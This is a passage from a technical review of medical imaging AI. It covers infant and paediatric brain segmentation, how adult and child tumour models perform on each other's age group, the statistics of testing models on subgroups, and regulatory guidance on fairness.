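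At seven months, brightness doesn't distinguish cortex from white matter. Where the atlas gives an 80% chance of cortex, the scan doesn't change that estimate, so the segmentation program reproduces the atlas's average brain instead of the baby's own folds. A neural network trained on adult scans has learned the same link between brightness and tissue that the program uses. Swapping light and dark before segmentation would make a newborn's scan look more like an adult's, but it would not help with a four-month-old's, which needs the swap only at the front of the brain.

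Babies' brains also grow fast, doubling in volume in the first two years, which increases their length, width and height by about a quarter. A network needs small voxels to resolve a newborn's anatomy, but small voxels use a lot of memory when the image also has to hold a toddler's brain. Scanners are usually built for adults, so the image often includes a baby's chest, arms or even legs, and these can be brighter than the brain if they lie closer to the coil. Technicians sometimes end a session early because a child keeps moving, which leaves some children without the full set of scans that a program is designed to use.

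### One model for many ages

Most tools for infant brains cover a narrow range of ages or one type of scan. In December 2025 Hoffmann and colleagues presented BabySeg, a single network meant to work from extremely preterm birth to age five. It accepts any number of scans of the same child, so it can still run without a T2-weighted image.

The training data came from 758 newborns, many of them preterm, and 67 babies aged 1 to 9 months. Training mixes synthetic images of random contrast with real scans whose brightness values the software remaps at random. The synthetic images give each structure on each side of the brain a single brightness, so they do not properly reproduce a cortex that changes from bright to dark along its length. Real scans from the months of contrast reversal show this change, which is probably a good reason to include them.

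BabySeg was compared with two tools built specifically for infants, Infant-SynthSeg and BIBSNet, which also use domain randomisation. BabySeg was generally one of the two most accurate methods. Its average Dice score never fell far below 0.70, while each of the others did so in several tests. Both other tools made large errors on a preterm baby scanned 26 weeks after the mother's last period. BIBSNet also outlined too little of the brain of a child aged 4.7 years, probably because the brain was too big for its alignment template.

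The tests provide less evidence about the hardest age, 6 to 8 months. Of the 45 test subjects, 30 were newborns and the other 15 ranged from birth to age five, so very few can have been that age.

In *Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation*, Dibble, Savardi and colleagues (2025) trained a two-level network, LODi, starting with adult scans. The lower level works on a shrunken copy of the scan and learned from 1,049 adult scans roughly where each structure lies. The researchers then froze the lower level's weights and trained the upper level, which handles fine detail, on 677 scans of children under two.

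A planned comparison of LODi with the widely used adult programs FreeSurfer, CAT12 and FSL was dropped because all three did so poorly on infants in a first test. LODi was more accurate than SynthSeg and a newer adult program for nearly every structure. That comparison favours LODi because the reference labels came from Infant FreeSurfer, an atlas-based program for babies that had also supplied LODi's training labels.

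A fairer comparison is with the same network trained only on infants, since both versions learned from the same labels. On 30 scans from two outside collections, the version first trained on adults did better. Learning coarse anatomy from adults apparently helps with infants, provided the network relearns how brightness relates to tissue type. The larger test, on 1,219 scans, is weaker evidence than its size suggests. One of its two source collections contains 1,869 scans of 349 children, and Dibble and colleagues describe splitting the data by scan rather than by child, so some children may have been in both the training and test sets.

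In *A deep learning model for brain segmentation across pediatric and adult populations*, Simarro, Meyer and colleagues (2024) tried to make one network, icobrain-dl, work across nearly the whole lifespan. They trained one version on 223 children and young people, another on 167 patients from adult datasets, and a third on all 390, aged 2 to 81. They compared the results with manual outlines.

| Test group | Combined model (Dice) | Age-specific model (Dice) |
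|---|---|---|
| 103 children aged 4–16 | 0.822 | 0.808 |
| 30 adults aged 18–90 | 0.826 | 0.819 |

The combined model's small lead may only reflect its having more training data than either of the others. In children, it had a higher Dice score than the child-only model for the hippocampus (0.79 against 0.71) but a lower one for the grey matter of the cerebellum (0.84 against 0.87). Still, a hospital that uses one model for all ages avoids switching programs when a patient turns 18, and the effect of a switch could look like a change in the brain.

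The result does not apply to babies. White matter is already brighter than gray matter by age two, so icobrain-dl did not have to handle the reversed contrast of infant scans, and the youngest child in its accuracy test was four.

### Adult tumour models on children

Tumours add a second difference between children and adults, because the disease itself differs. Most of the evidence comes from the Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) challenge, an annual competition that for years covered only adult gliomas, tumours that arise from the brain's supporting cells. Entrants outline several regions, including the enhancing tumour, which lights up after an injection of the contrast agent gadolinium. The tumour core is the enhancing tumour plus dead tissue and solid tumour that does not light up. The whole tumour is the core plus oedema, the swelling around it.

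In 2022 the organisers tested the leading adult-trained models on children for the first time, using 60 cases of diffuse midline glioma, a fast-growing childhood tumour. The winning entry, which Zeineldin, Karar and colleagues (2022) describe in *Multimodal CNN Networks for Brain Tumor Segmentation in MRI*, combined three networks trained on 1,251 adult cases. These are its average Dice scores:

| Test set | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
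|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS adults | 0.929 | 0.879 | 0.880 |
| Patients from sub-Saharan Africa | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.902 |
| Children | 0.795 | 0.264 | not reported |

The model outlined the whole tumour well in the typical child, with a median Dice of 0.88, but a few very poor results pulled the average down. For the tumour core, the median Dice was 0.015, so in half of the children the core the model outlined barely overlapped the real one.

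The African scans also came from a population outside the training data, and the model did better on them than on its home test set. An unfamiliar source of scans alone therefore does not explain a core score of 0.26.

Zeineldin and colleagues blame the variety of tissue inside childhood tumours, the small size of children's brains and the lack of annotated data. The first reason is hard to accept as it stands, since adult gliomas are also a mixture of tissues and the model handled them well. What differs more clearly is which tissues are there. Fathi Kazerooni, Khalili and colleagues (2025), in *BraTS-PEDs*, compare the main adult tumour, glioblastoma, with diffuse midline glioma:

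| | Glioblastoma in adults | Diffuse midline glioma in children |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place | Frontal and temporal lobes | Pons, part of the brainstem |
| Usual age at diagnosis | Median 64 | 5 to 10 |
| Enhancing tumour | Common | Often small or absent |
| Dead tissue | Common | Often unclear at diagnosis |
| Frequency | 3 in 100,000 people | About three times rarer |

A network trained on glioblastoma learns that the tumour core is an enhancing rim around a necrotic centre, and that non-enhancing tissue that is bright on FLAIR is often oedema. Many midline gliomas have neither the rim nor the necrotic centre. The network can still find the abnormal area, because it is bright on FLAIR at any age, but it has little basis for deciding which part is core.

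### Three years of the paediatric challenge

BraTS added a separate challenge for children in 2023. The organisers scored each lesion individually and gave zero for any that was missed or falsely detected, which is stricter than one Dice score for the whole scan. They barred entrants from using any other training data. All 24 test children came from Yale, which had supplied no training scans. The training set grew to 261 children in 2024, and Bengtsson, Keles and colleagues (2024) held back 26 of them to test their own model in *A New Logic for Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation*. The 2025 challenge had 86 new test cases. Yi, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe the winning entry in *Frequency-Aware Ensemble Learning for BraTS 2025 Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation*.

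| | Children in training | Children in test | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, top four teams | 98 | 24 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.65 |
| 2024 data, Bengtsson and colleagues | 235 | 26 | 0.866 | 0.853 | 0.691 |
| 2025, winner | 261 | 86 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.729 |

By 2025 the whole-tumour score for children matched the 2022 score for adults, with about a fifth as many training cases. The enhancing-tumour score was still well below the adult one.

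Some of the rise in the core score from 0.26 in 2022 to about 0.8 in 2023 may come from a change of definition rather than from training on 98 children instead of 1,251 adults. According to *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023* (Fathi Kazerooni, Khalili and colleagues, 2023), the children's counterpart of the core in the 2022 test was the enhancing and cystic parts. These are small in many midline gliomas, and small regions get low Dice scores. In the 2023 results, the core includes all solid tumour. If a child has no oedema, the core is then the same as the whole tumour, which probably explains why the two scores are nearly equal in 2025.

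The scores for oedema need even more care. If a child has no oedema, the score is 1 when the model marks none and 0 when it wrongly marks even a few voxels. On the 91 validation cases of 2025, the networks that Yi and colleagues tried scored between 0.934 and 0.967. Those figures equal 85/91 and 88/91, and the separate score for boundary accuracy was identical each time. Every child therefore seems to have scored either 0 or 1, mostly in cases with no oedema.

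*NeuroTS-Net* (2026) reports that all the methods it compared scored zero for oedema on the official validation set. These zeros and the near-perfect score could reflect much the same ability if the later comparison counted only children who had oedema.

Enhancing tumour has the same problem in a milder form. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation*, scored 0.826 for it on the validation cases, well above the eventual winner's 0.689. They penalised false positives in training, reclassified doubtful voxels using the ratio of brightness after the injection to brightness before it, and deleted any isolated patch of enhancing tumour smaller than 160 mm³, about the size of a pea. Deleting small patches raises the score in children who have no enhancement, but it also erases small areas of real enhancement. They tuned the size limit on the validation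 cases, so the 0.826 is probably optimistic.

Cysts are harder still. The 2025 winner averaged 0.627 on them, with a standard deviation of 0.453. That is close to the largest possible for that average, so the network usually got a child's cysts either nearly right or completely wrong. In 2023 the same was sometimes true of whole tumours. For one child, two of the four best entries found almost nothing, while the other two scored 0.60 and 0.70.

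Neuroradiologists made the reference outlines by correcting the output of other networks. This saves a lot of work but may inflate the scores of similar networks. The challenge also leaves out poor-quality scans, and it excludes babies under one month old because their myelin and image contrast are changing so fast.

### Child-trained models on adults

Bengtsson and colleagues also tested the reverse, applying models trained on children to 100 adult gliomas. Their own model scored 0.877 for the whole tumour, slightly higher than on held-out children. It scored higher for enhancing tumour in adults (0.815) than in children (0.691), presumably because adults usually have a good deal of it.

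The core score was only 0.549. The model found 95% of the true core, but only 45% of the voxels it labelled as core were correct, so the predicted core must have been about twice the size of the real one. Bengtsson and colleagues explain that childhood tumours have far less oedema, so the model had few examples to learn from. The model also labels as solid tumour anything in the tumour that it cannot identify as enhancing, cystic or oedema. In adults, it labelled much of the oedema as core. The team's version of the 2023 challenge's best entry scored exactly zero for adult oedema.

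A plain nnU-Net trained on the same children did better on the adult core, at 0.609, because it left unidentified areas blank. Otherwise, it failed in much the same way.

In this study, the same model's whole-tumour score fell from 0.866 to 0.681 on 30 other children, who had slow-growing, low-grade gliomas. The score had not fallen when the model moved from children to adults with fast-growing tumours. Two other radiologists outlined the low-grade tumours, which may account for some of the drop, but tumour type seems to matter more here than age.

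### Adult tools used unchanged in children

Hospitals use adult software on children partly because there is little else. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which only 4 of 213 regulated radiology products were clearly labelled for use in children. They searched ten years of literature for studies that tested adult-trained models on children without retraining, and found 20. Eighteen of these reported a loss of performance.

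Only two of the 20 studies used MRI, both of the brain. In one, the best of three networks for outlining stroke damage had a Dice score of 0.79 in adults and 0.57 in children. In the other, a network trained on adults to label the whole brain scored 0.82 in children, and 0.90 after retraining on children. The retraining lowered its score in adults from 0.715 to 0.698. Retraining on a mixture of adults and children instead gave 0.89 in children and 0.704 in adults. The adult and child scores in that study come from different reference labels, so only the changes within each age group mean much.

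Laborie and colleagues conclude that imaging tools perform worst on children aged two and under. Applying this to brain MRI is an extrapolation, because the evidence comes from chest X-rays and body CT. A program designed for adults outlined lungs with a Dice score of 0.94 in teenagers but 0.37 in children under two, whose lungs have a different shape. Babies' brains also have reversed contrast on MRI, so adult MRI tools are unlikely to do any better.

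### Too little data or a different disease

Researchers usually attribute poor results on childhood tumours to a shortage of training scans and to differences between childhood and adult tumours. The shortage is certainly real. Griffiths-King, Mulvany and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation of paediatric brain tumours using diffusion-weighted MRI*, found 107 usable patients in scans from one children's hospital between 2005 and 2022. *Auto3DSeg for Brain Tumor Segmentation from 3D MRI in BraTS 2023 Challenge* (2025) attributes its small paediatric dataset to the rarity of gliomas in children. The paediatric scores also rose as the training set grew from 98 to 261, although the networks and the test children changed as well.

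Adult scans are a poor substitute for children's scans, which suggests that the shortage of children's scans is not the main problem. Yi and colleagues trained a network on children's scans from scratch and again after pretraining it on 1,251 adult tumours. Pretraining raised the Dice score by about one point out of 100, although there were nearly five times as many adult scans as children's. The benefit can be larger, as in a study of low-grade childhood glioma that Griffiths-King and colleagues describe, where adult pretraining clearly beat both training from scratch and using the adult model unchanged. The adult model in that study still needed children's scans before it worked well.

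Models trained on adults and models trained on children could each find a tumour in the other group, but both made errors in dividing it into parts, which is where the adult and childhood diseases differ. Training on more adult scans would not enable a network to recognise the core of a midline glioma.

Training-set size probably matters more for the parts of childhood tumours that are rare even among children, such as cysts and oedema. A training set of 261 children may contain only a few dozen good examples of some of them. A direct test would be to train one network on 261 adults and another on 261 children, then score each on its own age group. If the adult network still did much better on enhancing tumour, the cause would have to be the disease, and collecting more children's scans would only partly close the gap.

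## What subgroup tests can and cannot show

Many subgroup comparisons include very few people. For example, each test set used by Klingenberg and colleagues had nine patients of each sex. In groups that small, chance can create a large performance gap or hide one.

### How precise an AUC is

In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. For p patients and h healthy people,

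SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (p × h)

Here A is the AUC. Q₁ is the chance that two random patients both score higher than one random healthy person, and Q₂ is the chance that one random patient scores higher than two random healthy people. Hanley and McNeil estimate both from the AUC:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

An AUC of 0.88, close to A4-MR's best result for Alzheimer's disease, gives a Q₁ of 0.786 and a Q₂ of 0.824. With 25 patients and 25 healthy people, the standard error of that AUC is 0.05.

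The gap between two groups' AUCs includes the error in each, so its standard error is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.071. By the usual convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.14 here, or 14 points on a 100-point scale. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups, keeping the AUC at 0.88.

| Patients and healthy people in each group | Standard error of each AUC | Smallest significant gap (points) | True gap that a study would detect four times in five (points) |
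|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of each | 0.050 | 14 | 20 |
| 100 of each | 0.025 | 7 | 10 |
| 250 of each | 0.016 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.008 | 2 | 3 |

The last column is larger because measured gaps vary around the true gap. If the true gap were 14 points, a study with 25 people in each group would measure less than 14 points about half the time. Three equal age bands in the ADNI sample that D'souza and colleagues used would each hold about 113 Alzheimer's patients, so the true gap between two bands would have to be at least about 9 points for the study to detect it reliably.

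The scarcer class limits the precision of a subgroup's AUC, so when patients are few, adding more healthy volunteers barely helps. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, 20 patients and 480 healthy people give the same standard error as 25 of each. The formula slightly overstates the error here. If scores follow bell curves, the 500 people give about the same precision as 40 of each.

Sensitivity is the measure most likely to reveal an age gap, but it is even harder to compare between groups. Its estimates are noisier because they use only the patients. With a sensitivity of 80%, a gap between two groups must reach 22 points to be statistically significant if each group has 25 patients, or 7 points if each has 250.

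### Repeated splits of one cohort

Researchers with a small cohort often split it into training and test sets many times and average the results. Suppose a cohort has 125 patients and 125 healthy people of each sex, and the researchers draw 100 random test sets, each with 25 patients and 25 healthy people of each sex. One test set gives a standard error of 0.05 for each sex. If the 100 results were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.005.

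The test sets from repeated random splits of one cohort are not independent, because each patient appears in about 20 of the 100 test sets. Averaging over many splits gives roughly the AUC of a single test on the whole cohort, which has a standard error of 0.022. If the model's AUC is 0.02 higher in women than in men, a test that treats the splits as independent gives a p-value of about 0.005, while one that allows for the reuse of patients gives about 0.5. Running 1,000 splits would lower the first p-value to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, even though the patients would be the same. The tiny p-values reported by Klingenberg and colleagues and by Petersen and colleagues have the same weakness.

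Repeated splits show how much a result depends on which people trained the network. Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much it depends on which people were in the test set. They draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recompute the performance gap between subgroups. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval.

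A bootstrap must resample patients, not scans. If 250 scans come from 50 patients and scores from the same patient have a correlation of 0.8, the scans carry about as much information as 60 scans of different people. Resampling individual scans treats all 250 as independent and makes the interval too narrow.

### No significant difference is not equality

With 25 patients and 25 healthy people per group, a true gap of 8 points would be statistically significant in only one study in five. The other four would find no significant difference, and a reader could easily conclude that the model works equally well in both groups.

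Large studies can have the same problem. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict whether a tumour would light up after a gadolinium injection, using only scans taken without one. They collected 11,089 scanning sessions and tested on 1,109. Balanced accuracy did not differ significantly between women (83.0%) and men (81.6%), but the confidence intervals imply that the true gap could be anywhere from 11 points in men's favour to 14 points in women's.

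The interval is so wide because only 117 of the 1,109 test sessions showed no enhancement, and the patient's sex was recorded for only about half of all sessions. The specificity estimate for each sex was therefore based on roughly 30 sessions.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two groups are equal. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest gap they would accept as harmless. They conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. A small study has a wide interval, so it fails the test instead of passing by default.

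A study can test whether a classifier's AUC differs by less than 0.05 between two groups by checking that the 95% interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin. With 25 patients and 25 healthy people in each group, the interval extends 0.14 either side of the measured gap, so the test can never succeed. With 250 of each, it succeeds only if the measured gap is below about 0.007. If the AUC is truly equal in both groups, a study needs about 510 patients and 510 healthy people in each to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within the margin.

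Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, chose this margin in advance to test NeuroVFM, a foundation model trained on 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes from the University of Michigan's hospitals. They tested it on data from the following year, including more than 29,000 brain MRIs, which they scored for 74 diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they compared the AUC for each scanner manufacturer and field strength with the AUC in the full test set. They counted a group as equivalent only if the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely within ±0.05. Most diagnoses stayed within this margin.

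This standard is stricter than a search for significant differences, but it can still miss differences between groups. Comparing a group with the full test set, which includes that group, understates the difference between groups. Two equally large groups with AUCs 8 points apart would each differ from the overall figure by only about 4 points, and both could pass.

The minimum group size was also only ten scans with the diagnosis and ten without. At the model's average AUC of 0.925, ten positive scans leave an uncertainty of roughly ±0.1 in the AUC, so the test could rarely show equivalence for a diagnosis with so few scans.

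An AUC margin of 0.05 also allows a substantial difference in care. If scores follow bell curves and the threshold gives a specificity of 90%, an AUC of 0.925 corresponds to a sensitivity of 77.5%, and an AUC of 0.875 to 63.5%. The model would miss 14 more of every 100 patients in the group with the lower AUC, yet an AUC difference of 0.05 would only just fail the test.

For age and sex, Kondepudi and colleagues averaged the AUC over all 74 diagnoses instead of applying the equivalence test, and reported "no material differences". This average can hide a serious problem in one diagnosis, because a 20-point gap there moves the average by only 0.3 points.

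### The same patient in training and test

Data leakage, which happens when information about the test set reaches the model during training, can also hide gaps. Studies such as ADNI scan the same people repeatedly. If one scan of a person is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can recognise the person's brain and repeat the diagnosis it learned.

Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is, and it can inflate the results for one group more than another. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 85% in men and 70% in women, and half of the women's test scans, but none of the men's, come from patients the network also saw in training. If it gets all of those right, its measured sensitivity in women is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70%, or 85%. The test would then show no gap between men and women, although the model would still miss more cases in women when used on new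 patients.

Splitting by person instead of by scan prevents this within one dataset, but public collections also overlap. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (Ghamizi, Kanli and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 of 146 collections of 3D brain images were duplicates or variants of others. These 18 contained about 6% of the images. A model pretrained on several collections may therefore be tested on scans that were in its pretraining data under another name.

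Ruffle and colleagues split their data by patient and deleted scans from different collections that had a correlation above 0.95 with each other. They kept the test set locked until they had finished developing the model. The duplicate check would catch copies of the same image, but it could miss two scans of one patient taken months apart if the collections gave that patient different identifiers.

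Kondepudi and colleagues split training and test data by date and tested the model on everyone scanned in the test year. Some of these patients had probably been scanned at the same hospitals before, so their earlier scans could have been in the training data. This matches how the model would work in Michigan, where many patients return for follow-up, but it may make performance look better than it would be at a hospital that contributed no training data.

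### Many groups and their combinations

The more groups researchers compare, the more false positives they get. With 20 independent comparisons and no true gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that level by the number of comparisons.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real gaps harder to find. With 250 patients and 250 healthy people in each group, the smallest significant AUC gap rises from 4 points to 7 when there are 20 comparisons. This trade-off is sensible for someone trying to prove that a gap exists, but not for a developer trying to show that a model is safe, because testing more groups makes each gap less likely to count as significant. An equivalence test avoids the incentive to test more groups because uncertainty counts against the developer.

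Testing one characteristic at a time can miss a gap entirely. In this invented example, each of the four groups has the same number of patients:

| Sensitivity | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 75 and over | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| All ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Reporting sensitivity by sex and then by age could show 80% for every group even if the model misses three times as many older women as older men. Real gaps are unlikely to cancel exactly, but even partial cancellation would make them look smaller.

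Testing combinations of characteristics leaves few patients in each group. Two sexes, three age bands and two field strengths make 12 groups, so even 250 patients average only about 21 per group. Researchers can choose in advance a few combinations they have reason to worry about, such as patients under 70 on 3 T scanners.

### Missing information about patients

Researchers can test a classifier on a subgroup only if the data record who belongs to it. Ruffle and colleagues had ages for only 46.8% of their sessions and 50.9% of the test set, mainly because ages are removed from the adult BraTS collections before release. None of their ten sources recorded race or ethnicity.

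Among test patients of known age, balanced accuracy was 76.5% in those under 30 and 83.3% in those aged 30 and over. The confidence intervals overlap, and Ruffle and colleagues conclude that the model performed similarly across ages, apart from a weaker result in children. But the intervals are also compatible with balanced accuracy being 24 points lower in the under-30s. In children, balanced accuracy was 73.9%, with a confidence interval from 55.5% to 90.0%, so the model could be barely better than chance or as good as it is in adults.

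Missing ages also make the comparison less representative, because whole collections lack them. A model could work well on young adults in collections that record age and badly on those in collections that don't. If a test set includes ages for half of the young patients with the disease and the model detects 80% of that half, its sensitivity in all young patients could be between 40% and 90%.

Removing ages protects privacy, since a rare tumour and an exact age could together help identify someone. But collections could publish ages in ten-year bands, which would reveal much less and usually be enough for a subgroup test.

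### People who do not fit their group's profile

Even a well-powered comparison of groups can miss individuals for whom a model reliably fails. Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied this with functional MRI in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*. They trained models to tell high scorers from low scorers on 16 cognitive tests, using measurements of how strongly activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. The models did better than chance on 14 of the tests.

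In one study, researchers trained each model 100 times on different subsets of people and counted how often it misclassified each person. Most participants were nearly always classified correctly, and a smaller group was nearly always misclassified. The pattern held in two other datasets. If errors were random, most people would have been misclassified about half the time.

Education helps to explain who was in the smaller group. People with more education tended to score higher on the tests, and the models often misclassified educated people with low scores and less educated people with high scores. Age, race and head movement in the scanner were linked to the errors in similar ways. The models had no information about race, but they often misclassified high scorers from racialised groups as low scorers and white low scorers as high scorers.

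A model trained on correctly classified people from one dataset also did worse than chance on misclassified people from another. This is partly due to the design, because similar models had already failed on the second group. But it also shows that the failures were not specific to one sample, since models trained elsewhere misclassified the same kinds of people.

A subgroup table that reports only accuracy or balanced accuracy can hide differences in a model's errors between groups. Suppose half of each education group are high scorers. Among people with little education, a model correctly classifies 90% of low scorers and 60% of high scorers. Among the highly educated, it correctly classifies 60% of low scorers and 90% of high scorers. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 75% in each group, but it misclassifies 40% of high scorers with little education and only 10% of highly educated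 high scorers. Reporting error rates separately for each true label within each group would show this difference.

Greene and colleagues studied brain activity and test scores, not atrophy and dementia, so their error rates do not apply to Alzheimer's classifiers. The same mechanism plausibly does, since the healthy older people and younger patients misclassified by a shared threshold also differ from the typical member of their diagnostic group. Researchers who already repeat their splits could count each person's errors in the same way and check what the frequently misclassified people have in common.

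### What developers report

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 86 foundation models for brain images, using papers found up to early 2025, and found only six whose developers had explicitly considered bias, in quite different ways. BrainFound's developers used a training set that was 52% male. CLIP-T2Med's developers proposed a new measure of gender bias and tested their model with it. Med-SAM-Brain's developers reported results for children and for patients from sub-Saharan Africa, but did not balance the training data.

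Klingenberg and colleagues still measured a gap after balancing the training data, so balancing does not replace a subgroup test. A developer who wants to know whether a model works for women has to measure its errors in women.

Newer models seem to be published with subgroup results more often. A4-MR, Neuro-JEPA, AdaptAD and NeuroVFM all came with some, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

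### What regulators ask for

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on what developers should submit for review before selling medical software. It recommends that developers write a plan before the test for analysing performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment. It also says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. Confidence intervals should account for repeated measurements of the same patient.

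The sample-size advice is weaker. A developer that claims a particular level of performance in a subgroup should test enough people to support the claim statistically. A developer that makes no such claim needs only "reasonable numbers" in each group. A company could therefore test 25 patients and 25 healthy people of each sex, make no claim about either sex, and fail to detect a 14-point gap. If demographic information is missing, the developer should explain why, justify evaluating the device without it, and describe how it has controlled the resulting risks.

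The FDA draft also warns that telling users about a significant risk in some patients may not be enough to control it. For example, if a model often misses dementia in people under 70, saying so in the manual might not make the model acceptable for that age group.

None of this is binding. FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and it had not finished the document by October 2026. It had put the document on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

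The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes to AI devices that developers plan in advance. Retraining a model can create a performance gap between subgroups that the previous version did not have, so each new version needs its own subgroup results.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used, and to examine the data for biases that could affect health. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. Neither article sets a minimum group size or a maximum performance gap between groups. As adopted, the Act counts AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess them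 before sale, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

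## Ways to reduce the gaps

Some subgroup gaps come from how researchers prepare data and train the model. Better preparation can shrink these gaps without a special fairness method. The best evidence for this comes from a study of three brain disorders.

### Careful training

Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2022), in *Bias in Machine Learning Models Can Be Significantly Mitigated by Careful Training*, pooled scans from several research collections for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism. Software measured the volumes of 145 brain regions, and the models used those measurements instead of the images.

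The baseline was a small neural network that received the volumes after simple rescaling. For the careful version, the researchers filled in missing values, reshaped skewed distributions, searched for good training settings, and combined the predictions of many different models in an ensemble. They divided the people into five parts and tested on each in turn, so every comparison between groups uses five AUCs per group.

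| | Alzheimer's disease | Schizophrenia | Autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,596 | 1,019 | 669 |
| AUC, baseline network | 0.924 | 0.806 | 0.572 |
| AUC, same network with careful training | 0.924 | 0.762 | 0.565 |
| AUC, ensemble | 0.935 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| Significant gaps, baseline network | Sex, age | Sex, age, study | Sex, age |
| Significant gaps, careful training | None | Study | None |
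| Significant gaps, ensemble | None | None | None |

In Alzheimer's disease, the baseline network ranked women more accurately than men and did worse in people over 80. The over-80s were not the smallest age group, so a shortage of scans does not explain the age gap. Preprocessing seems to have mattered more than tuning. A network with long tuning but poor preprocessing kept its gaps. Another with good preprocessing and a tenth of the tuning time had none, though its AUC was only 0.896.

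The last two rows of the table look better than they are. A gap counted only if it was significant at the 1% level, which with five values per group requires the averages to differ by about twice the spread between test sets. For the sex gap in Alzheimer's disease, careful training moved the p-value from 0.002 to 0.086, so the gap no longer counted. But the effect size, Cohen's f, fell only from 1.13 to 0.69, and anything above 0.4 is conventionally considered large.

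Cohen's f measures the gap relative to the spread between test sets, and that spread grew. The standard deviation of the overall AUC rose from 0.008 to 0.013. If the spread within each sex grew in the same proportion, f would have dropped to 0.70 with no change in the gap. An equivalence test would avoid this problem, because extra noise makes it harder to pass.

Error rates at the decision threshold are better evidence that the ensemble narrows the gap between men and women. The difference in sensitivity between men and women with Alzheimer's disease averaged 16 percentage points for the baseline network and 4 for the ensemble. The difference in predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, fell from 16 points to 3.

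The design also made the task fairly easy. The Alzheimer's data included only people whose diagnosis stayed the same throughout follow-up, which excluded many of the doubtful cases. Every collection supplied both training and test data, so the models were never tested on data from an unfamiliar hospital. The models also used a table of volumes, which contains no background or contrast that could mislead a network. Careful training takes little effort and is worth doing for any model, but the study does not show that it would have closed the sex gap that Klingenberg and colleagues found with a network that used whole scans.

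### Fairness criteria that conflict

A developer has to decide which gap to close, because a model generally cannot have the same sensitivity, specificity and calibration in every group if the disease is more common in one of them.

In the data Moayedikia and colleagues used to predict dementia, 15.0% of people aged 70 or under developed it during follow-up, compared with 28.3% of those over 70. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and specificity in both groups.

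| Per 1,000 people | Up to 70 | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Develop dementia | 150 | 283 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 226 |
| Wrongly flagged | 170 | 143 |
| Chance that a flagged person develops dementia | 41% | 61% |

The error rates are equal, but a flagged person's chance of developing dementia differs by age. The developer could instead make that chance 50% in both groups. Keeping sensitivity at 80% would then require a false-positive rate of 14% in the younger group and 32% in the older one.

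The same conflict affects probabilities. If a model is calibrated within a group, its average prediction there equals the prevalence p. Let a be the average probability it gives to patients and b the average it gives to healthy people. Then

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

and rearranging gives

b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If sensitivity and specificity were equal in both age groups at every threshold, a and b would each be the same in both groups, and so would the left side. But the right side is 0.18 for the younger group and 0.39 for the older one. The equation could hold for both groups only if they had equal prevalence or the model were perfect, with a = 1 and b = 0.

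Some studies also report demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Here even a perfect model would fail this test, because it would flag 15% of younger people and 28% of older ones. Demographic parity is therefore a poor target for dementia, although it does less harm in research samples where about half of every group is ill.

The right fairness goal depends on how the model is used. A screening tool that leads to a cheap blood test could reasonably aim for equal sensitivity across groups. A model that gives the doctor a probability needs to be calibrated in every group, even though its error rates will then differ.

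### What each remedy acts on

Gaps have different causes, so a remedy that works for one can be useless for another.

| Remedy | Cause it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the training data | A link between group and diagnosis | Discarded scans, or dependence on synthetic ones |
| Separate models | Disease that looks different in each group | Less training data per model |
| Extra weight for one group | Too few examples of that group | Needs labelled scans from the group and the original training data |
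| Thresholds set by age and scanner | Scores that shift up or down | Needs local data and does not improve ranking |
| Training to ignore age or sex | Use of age or sex as a shortcut | Can remove signs of disease |
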